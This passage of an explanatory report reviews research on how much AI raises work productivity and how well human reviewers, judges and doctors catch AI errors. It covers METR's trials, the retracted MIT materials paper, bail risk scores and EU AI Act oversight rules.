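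The gap between speed and value arises partly because people take on different work when they have AI. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of her week on her usual work and four hours building a website with AI that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 156 hours, so she is 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent three weeks on that website, and it may add little to her research.

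METR doubts even the survey answers about value. Developers in its first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, an error of about 40 percentage points. METR's employees, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have corrected for the usual overestimate, overcorrected for it, or had work that suits AI less.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two and was confident that both had exaggerated. It was suspicious of two others and had too little information about another two. The seventh probably had agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased the quantity of work more than its value.

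Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. Still, METR considers the average answers plausible. Most of the relevant experiments tested AI from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are more recent, so better AI may explain part of the difference between their results.

Records of finished work don't rely on people's memory, but the tasks themselves can still change when people use AI. Epoch AI had three language models estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the main contributors produced more than 24 estimated hours of work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less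 or built it differently. The three models' estimates ranked the changes in much the same order, but for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

### What happens when people withhold tasks?

METR's second trial had the opposite problem, because many developers kept back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The effect can be large. Suppose that all of a programmer's tasks take equally long by hand. With AI, 70% of them take 10% less time and the other 30% take 60% less. Her average saving is

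0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%.

If she withholds all the tasks in the second group, the study finds a saving of 10%. If she withholds half of them, it finds about 19%. Randomisation can't correct this, because the coin toss only determines how she does the tasks she has submitted. The 10% is a sound estimate for those tasks, but it is too low for her job as a whole. The error is larger if the withheld tasks also take longer. If she withholds the whole group and each task in it takes twice as long by hand as the others, her true saving is 33%, but the study still finds 10%.

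Researchers can also choose tasks in a way that flatters AI, as the BCG team did with its shoe tasks.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more developers would agree to work without AI. It could also give everyone the same tasks, but then it would no longer be studying work the developers had chosen themselves. Developers could also list everything they plan to do, including the tasks they refuse to submit, and forecast how long each would take. The researchers could then at least estimate how much the study had missed.

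### Whose time, and which control group?

Agents make it hard to define how long a task took. Suppose two repairs would each take a programmer 50 minutes by hand. She starts an agent on the first, starts another on the second while she waits, and finishes both within 70 minutes. If she records each repair from start to finish, she may log 60 minutes for each. The total is then 120 minutes, compared with 100 by hand, so AI appears to have slowed her down by 20% when it saved her 30%. If she logs only the minutes she spent attending to each repair, she may leave out the time she lost switching between them. A more reliable method is to count how much comparable work people finish in a week, and to randomise people or whole weeks instead of single tasks.

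*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that members of the control group may use AI without permission. This usually makes the effect look smaller:

measured effect = effect of using AI × (share of the AI group using it − share of the control group using it).

If AI saves its users 20 minutes, and 80% of the AI group and 15% of the control group use it, the groups' average times differ by only 13 minutes. The ChatGPT writing experiment had rates close to these. Researchers who know both rates can calculate the 20 minutes from the 13, provided that control participants who use AI benefit as much as everyone else. But people who break the rules may not admit it, so software logs are better evidence of use than a questionnaire.

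Being in the control group can also change how people work. Some may put in less effort because they are disappointed, which exaggerates the benefit of AI. Others may try harder to prove that they don't need it, which hides some of the benefit.

### Do gains in the laboratory carry over to real work?

Many experiments last an hour or two and set a task that fits on a page. These tasks suit a chatbot and leave out much of what takes time at work, such as finding out what the client wants or fitting new code into an old system.

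Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity. The average gain was g = 0.33 (interval 0.09 to 0.58), but it differed greatly between settings:

| Setting | Studies | Gain in productivity (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 |
| Companies | 3 | 0.19 |
| Open-source projects | 4 | 0.01 |

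Only the laboratory gain differed significantly from zero. The difference in results could be due to the participants as well as the length of the tasks, since laboratory experiments often test students, while open-source contributors tend to know their code well. The lower figures are also very uncertain because there are so few studies outside the laboratory. Even so, companies will probably see smaller gains than the laboratory experiments found.

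Study quality may also matter. The average gain was 0.08 in studies with a lower risk of bias and 0.50 in the rest, although a difference that large could arise by chance about 9% of the time.

The novelty of a tool can make its measured effect too large or too small. People may work harder because the tool is exciting, or they may not yet know how to use it. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, most of the reduction in treatment errors came only after managers had coached the staff, so a trial that ended after the first month would have missed it. A trial that lasts for months can show whether the effect grows or fades.

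### Small trials and missing ones

A small trial is as likely to underestimate an effect as to overestimate it, but published results can still be too high on average if journals and researchers prefer positive findings. Suppose AI raises the share of right answers from 70% to 75%. With 50 people in each group, the measured gain has to be about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. If only significant gains get published, every published gain is more than three times the true gain of 5 points.

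Publication bias may have affected programming research, where Maier and colleagues found the same warning sign as Vaccaro and colleagues, that small studies tended to report larger gains. However, a standard check showed no sign of missing studies, and more than half of the productivity studies they included had not been peer reviewed, so journals can't have selected those. The pattern could also arise because laboratory experiments tend to be small and to use the tasks that suit AI best. The summary by Vaccaro and colleagues is more vulnerable to publication bias because it excludes unpublished work.

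Other fields give a rough idea of how much to discount a single result. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, only about half of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences have held up when researchers tested them with new data, and the effects in the new studies were typically less than half as large as in the originals.

The guidelines therefore recommend a stricter standard for new claims about AI, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The fall in accuracy among BCG consultants with GPT-4 meets this standard, at about 0.002, but the losses among the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs don't, at 0.02, and need another trial to confirm them. Registering the main measure in advance also helps, because it stops researchers from picking whichever of 20 measures happened to look best.

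### How quickly do the results age?

The AI model tested in an experiment is often out of date by the time the study appears in a journal, as the table shows. Some of these studies, including the BCG one, circulated earlier as working papers.

| Experiment | AI tested | Data collected | Published | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Early GPT model | From late 2020 | 2025 | 4 years |
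| Mammography (Gommers and colleagues) | Transpara | Women enrolled April 2021 to December 2022 | 2026 | 3 years after enrolment |
| BCG consultants (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | GPT-4, April 2023 version | May and June 2023 | March 2026 | 2 years 9 months |
| Diagnosis (Goh and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Late 2023 | 2024 | Up to a year |
| Procter & Gamble (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | May to July 2024 | 2026 | 2 years |
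| Legal work (Schwarcz and colleagues) | o1-preview and Vincent AI | October and November 2024 | 2026 | 1 to 2 years |
| First METR trial (Becker and colleagues) | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | 1 month |
| Second METR trial (Becker and colleagues) | Agents such as Claude Code and Codex | From August 2025 | February 2026 | Under 6 months |

Some of the delay is unavoidable. The mammography researchers had to wait two years to see which cancers the screening had missed. But language models change a lot in two years, since the length of the tasks they can complete, as METR measures it, now doubles every few months.

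Results that depend on what a model can do go out of date first. These include the minutes saved, the AI's score when it works alone, the rate of invented court cases, and the list of tasks beyond the jagged frontier. The finding that weaker workers gain most could also go out of date, because it depends on whether the AI's output is good enough to use as it stands.

Findings about people should last longer than findings about particular AI models. Doctors accepted wrong advice from image-reading software before they had chatbots, and workers can misjudge how much AI helps them whichever model they use. Vaccaro and colleagues found the overall pattern of augmentation without synergy with both older kinds of AI and generative AI, so it has already lasted through one big change in technology. But people who have worked with AI for years may check it differently from people who first met it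 in an experiment.

Maier and colleagues found that their running average for programmers' productivity gains levelled off at about g = 0.33 as they added studies up to 2025, even though the models had improved greatly. They suggest that the model's ability may not be the main thing that determines the gain. But the running average includes all the older studies, so it responds slowly to change, and few of the studies tested agents.

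### The paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper online called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an American company that had given an AI tool to its more than 1,000 researchers. With the tool, they reportedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. The technology news site The Decoder covered the paper and notes that *Nature* did too.

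Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom the student had thanked in a footnote, came to doubt the research and reported their concerns to the university. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025), MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn, and said the author was no longer at the university. MIT didn't publish the findings of its review, citing student privacy law, so outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong.

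The paper looked strong on the criteria discussed so far. It reported on a large sample of professionals doing their real jobs, and it measured patents and products instead of graders' opinions. But these strengths don't matter if the data can't be trusted, and readers couldn't check the records, which were said to come from an unnamed company. Researchers had been discussing the paper for six months by the time MIT spoke out.

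No journal had accepted this paper, so readers who waited for peer review would have avoided it. But peer review is a limited safeguard, because reviewers often don't see the raw data.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers disclose what they did, share their data and code, and have someone independent verify both. Sharing also exposes honest mistakes. The guidelines cite a finding that about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors, even in fields that require researchers to share data and code. METR published the data from both of its trials, which allowed an outside blogger to reanalyse the second. Companies often can't release their records, but a journal could still ask the company to confirm that the experiment happened and have an independent person compare a sample of the original records with the paper's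 data.

### Questions to ask about a new study

- Who chose the people and the tasks, and which ones did they leave out?
- What could the control group use, and did anyone check whether they used AI anyway?
- Did the researchers also test the AI alone?
- Did they check the work against a right answer, or did graders judge it? Could the graders tell who had used AI?
- Did the researchers measure time and quality themselves, or ask participants to estimate them?
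- Did the study last long enough for people to learn how to use the AI, and for its mistakes to come to light?
- Which model did participants use, and when?
- How wide is the confidence interval, and did the researchers name their main measure in advance?
- Has anyone outside the team examined the data or repeated the experiment?

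## What do the results mean for human oversight of AI?

Experts catch some of an AI's mistakes, but not reliably enough to be the only safeguard. Requiring a human to approve an AI's output protects people only if the reviewer notices the errors, has the time and authority to correct them, and doesn't replace right answers with wrong ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, sets similar conditions and points out that human intervention has its own risks.

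### Can the reviewer see the error?

Planted mistakes in an AI's advice misled even doctors trained to evaluate it critically. A more careful doctor could have caught those mistakes by checking the case notes, but some errors don't show up in any single case.

In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but the participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

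Suppose an AI recommends Mr Rossi over Ms Bianchi for a job. The recruiter has no way to rule out good reasons for the recommendation. A bias against women becomes visible only when someone compares several hundred recommendations and finds that the AI keeps recommending men over equally qualified women. A statistician with the firm's records is therefore more likely to detect it than a recruiter who approves one candidate at a time.

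### Four minutes per case

If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment and win without a trial. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued for debts respond, so the court's staff are often the only ones who check the claim. They receive up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen legal requirements.

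*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for companies that buy old debts. In 4%, a serious defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded less money, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before the judgment. The auditors needed 14 minutes per case on average. At that pace, reviewing 30,000 cases a year would take about 7,000 hours instead of 2,000.

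The researchers then built an assistant with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that judges whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the passages that support its answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it. Averaged over seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% without the assistant and 94% with it, a gain of 5.3 points, and students using it spent 26% less time on each requirement. The AI alone scored about 93%, slightly below the students who used it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

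Most of the claims were valid, so average accuracy is a poor measure of how many bad ones the students caught. With AI, they spotted 17 of 18 requests for too much money, compared with 11 of 18 without it. They spotted 9 of 11 defects that should have prevented a judgment when they had AI and 8 of 11 when they didn't, a difference too small to support a conclusion. The AI also reduced false alarms. Students using it wrongly found such a defect in 9% of the cases that had none, compared with 18% without it.

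The court had rejected none of the 92 requests that the researchers sampled, although six had a defect that should have prevented judgment. Students working without AI found most such defects, probably because they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. A court that gave its staff more time might catch many bad claims without AI, though it would also have to deal with more false alarms.

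### Does the reviewer dare to disagree?

A reviewer who has the legal power to overrule an AI may still have good reasons not to. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that it had this effect because it protected the judges from blame, since they could point to the algorithm if a released defendant committed a crime.

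Public pressure can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before they stood for re-election, then returned to their earlier behavior soon after the election. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra caution doesn't seem to have improved the judges' decisions.

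### When judges overrule a risk score

Bail decisions also show whether people overrule the right recommendations. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score much simpler than a language model. It adds up points for a defendant's age and criminal record to predict whether he will miss a court date or be arrested again. A local formula turns the points into a recommendation to release him on his signature or require cash bail, a deposit he must pay to go free.

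In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw the score only in randomly chosen cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the score and in 75.5% with it. The share of wrong decisions did not change significantly.

Researchers can't easily tell which decisions were wrong. A mistake is visible if a released defendant is arrested again, but not if the judge sets bail for someone who would have behaved well. Random assignment lets researchers calculate the difference in errors between the two groups without knowing the total in either, because both groups contain roughly the same number of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases 50 more of these people in one group, she must have set unnecessary bail for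 50 fewer.

On its own, the score would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. Llama 3, a 2024 language model that the researchers gave the same facts, would have done so too. The researchers varied how bad they considered unnecessary bail compared with a wrongful release, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad, and the score alone was never clearly better than the judge. In this trial, the judge's freedom to disagree protected defendants from a tool that was too harsh. These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases.

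An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women regardless of their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. If so, the score widened the gap in how the judge treated men and women, even though it does not use gender, because the judge applied it unevenly.

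*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a Utah trial with 9,855 first arrests, in which judges decided from written files without a hearing. The judges were harsher than the score. When it recommended release, judges who hadn't seen it released about 20% of defendants without cash bail, compared with about 28% for judges who had. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one values avoiding unnecessary bail. The more weight one gives to that harm, the more the analysis tends to favour showing judges the score.

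*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang), however, estimates that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of those decisions were no better than random. The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release defendants before trial and 54% of recommendations to detain them, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it didn't have. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, notes that the study covered only 62 judges, so only about six beat the algorithm. The judges who did worse often jailed defendants with an address in another state, which hardly predicts misconduct.

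Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges rely too much on algorithms. In Virginia, sentencing recommendations lost influence over time. Doctors often accept wrong advice, while judges seem more likely to reject advice without good reason. Making people more sceptical could therefore help in hospitals but do harm in courts.

### Which remedies reduce errors?

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether people rely less on wrong advice if the software makes them think first. They showed 199 crowdworkers photographs of meals and asked which ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave the right answer 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, and some of these also saw how confident it was when it was unsure. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

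| Share who chose the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation or confidence | AI with a forced answer, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think first more than tripled their accuracy when the AI was wrong, although people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so these people must have rejected more of the AI's right suggestions. Judging from the averages, they were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. Taken together, the three designs therefore changed which errors people made but had little effect on the total number. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference. People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best from the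 AI's mistakes.

The result may not carry over to professional work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice. Doctors who worked with a customised GPT-4 also gained no clear advantage from deciding first, and those who saw its opinion first scored slightly higher. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can lower performance.

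Explanations work better when they make the AI's answers easy to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. The Los Angeles assistant meets this condition, because reading one highlighted quotation is faster than searching a file of about 55 pages. Reviewers have to find in the documents how much was owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, and those who used the assistant made 62% fewer errors about this amount. But the trial had no group that saw the AI's answers without quotations, so the quotations may not be the reason for the improvement. In dermatology, passages that only seemed to support a wrong answer misled doctors.

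Feedback on outcomes might help people who use AI do better, but it is poorly tested. People who used AI did somewhat better in experiments that told them which answers were right, but the experiments didn't assign feedback at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar pattern among members of the public who predicted reoffending without AI. They did well in a study that gave them immediate feedback and considerably worse in studies that didn't. Courts would struggle to provide this feedback, because judges learn of their mistakes only when someone they release reoffends. Such one-sided feedback could teach judges to be too harsh.

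Dividing the work between people and AI has the strongest evidence, at least in mammography. The Swedish radiologists found more cancers with far fewer readings when an AI chose which images needed a second reader, although the AI also marked suspicious spots for them. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the best rule the researchers found for when to show the judge the risk score would have cut the rate of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

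*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops a general method for dividing work between AI and experts. Experts first grade a sample of the AI's answers by the standards they apply to their own work. The organisation then sets a rule for which answers to release and which to send to an expert, so that errors among the released answers stay below a limit. Suppose an insurer accepts 2% errors, and the graded sample shows 1.5% errors among claims where the AI is at least 95% confident and 6% among the rest. If the sample is large enough to rule out luck, the insurer could release the AI's answers for the first group and have people handle the second. The paper proves that any such method needs a minimum amount of expert grading. An insurer that uses an old sample for new kinds of claims loses the guarantee that errors will stay below its limit.

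### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools used in hiring, lending and courts. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them, stop them and "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities.

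The requirement for two people makes sense if they make mistakes independently. If each misses 30% of false matches, only 9% would get past both. But if both make mistakes on the same blurred photographs, the figure could be close to 30%.

The results of the trained doctors suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weaker protection. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a violation would be hard to prove. If a loan officer approves an AI's wrong recommendation, she may have trusted the AI too much, or she might have made the same mistake without it. Experiments can separate these explanations by comparing groups, but a court usually has only one decision to examine, and it may not even be clear what the right decision was.

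In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts. The National Law Review (2026) reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay gives companies and regulators time to test whether overseers catch errors, for example by planting errors for them to find.

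Ben Green goes further and argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that oversight rules can do harm. People can't reliably correct flawed algorithms, he writes, so a rule that relies on people to do so creates "a false sense of security". An agency can then adopt a tool that would otherwise be unacceptable and blame the employee who approved its output. Green would instead require agencies to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to seek public approval.

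The Wisconsin trial is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because the judge did avoid many of the score's unnecessarily harsh recommendations. But establishing that took a randomised trial, which agencies rarely run before they adopt an algorithm.

### Let the AI decide where it does better

Experts who review an AI that is more accurate than they are can improve the results only if they overrule it very selectively, and most don't. Some tasks might therefore go better without the experts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm replaced bail judges. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. When Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions, replacing judges where they made systematic mistakes still clearly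 improved the results, but whether replacing them everywhere did so depended on how one weighed crime against jail.

The main danger is that an AI that is better today may not stay better, because the population may change or the AI may meet a kind of case it has never seen. Once nobody else decides the cases, there are no independent answers to reveal a decline.

Supporters can reply that checking every case is a wasteful way to detect a decline. A hospital with 50,000 scans a year could have radiologists read a random 2% without seeing the AI's answer. Those 1,000 readings would be enough to detect a drop in the AI's accuracy from 95% to 90%, if the radiologists' own readings were reliable. They would probably not reveal a fault that affects one patient in 5,000.

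### Keep a human for what the averages miss

A fault like that is one reason to keep a human involved in every decision. A person may also notice that circumstances have changed, and a patient or defendant can demand an explanation from that person.

The experiments give little reason to trust reviewers to catch an AI's rare mistakes. In the experiment with lung pathologists, the AI was rarely wrong, but when it was, the pathologists usually ended up with the same wrong diagnosis. Reviewers who seldom decide for themselves may also lose the skill they need to catch mistakes. And it is unfair to hold a reviewer accountable for a decision she had only four minutes to check.

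Even an unreliable reviewer can be worth having if the AI's rare errors are bad enough. Suppose an AI makes one disastrous error in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching it but changes 20 right answers to wrong ones. If the disastrous error is as bad as 500 ordinary errors, she prevents the equivalent of 150 errors on average and causes 20. If it is as bad as 50, she prevents the equivalent of 15 and causes 20, so she does more harm than good. The case for a human reviewer depends on how severe the rare errors are, and few of the experiments measured that. Accountability is easier to arrange, since the law can hold the organisation that chose the AI responsible, as well as the employee who approved its answer.

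### Keep the human but change the job

Many of the failures came from badly designed tasks, in which reviewers had to check everything quickly, without easy access to the evidence, and never learned whether they were right. An employer can change each of these conditions. It can send people only the uncertain cases, show them the passage they need to check, and audit the AI's decisions in bulk for patterns that can't be seen in any single case.

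However, there is little evidence that such changes work outside experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most studies of oversight either use artificial checking tasks or are purely theoretical, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. Employers may also adopt only the parts that save money. A court could use the time saved by an AI assistant to check each case more thoroughly, or cut its staff and leave the remaining staff four minutes per case.

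The mammography trial partly answers this objection, because it took place in ordinary screening with more than 100,000 women. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court. The study could show whether staff keep reading the quotations once they are used to an assistant that is usually right.
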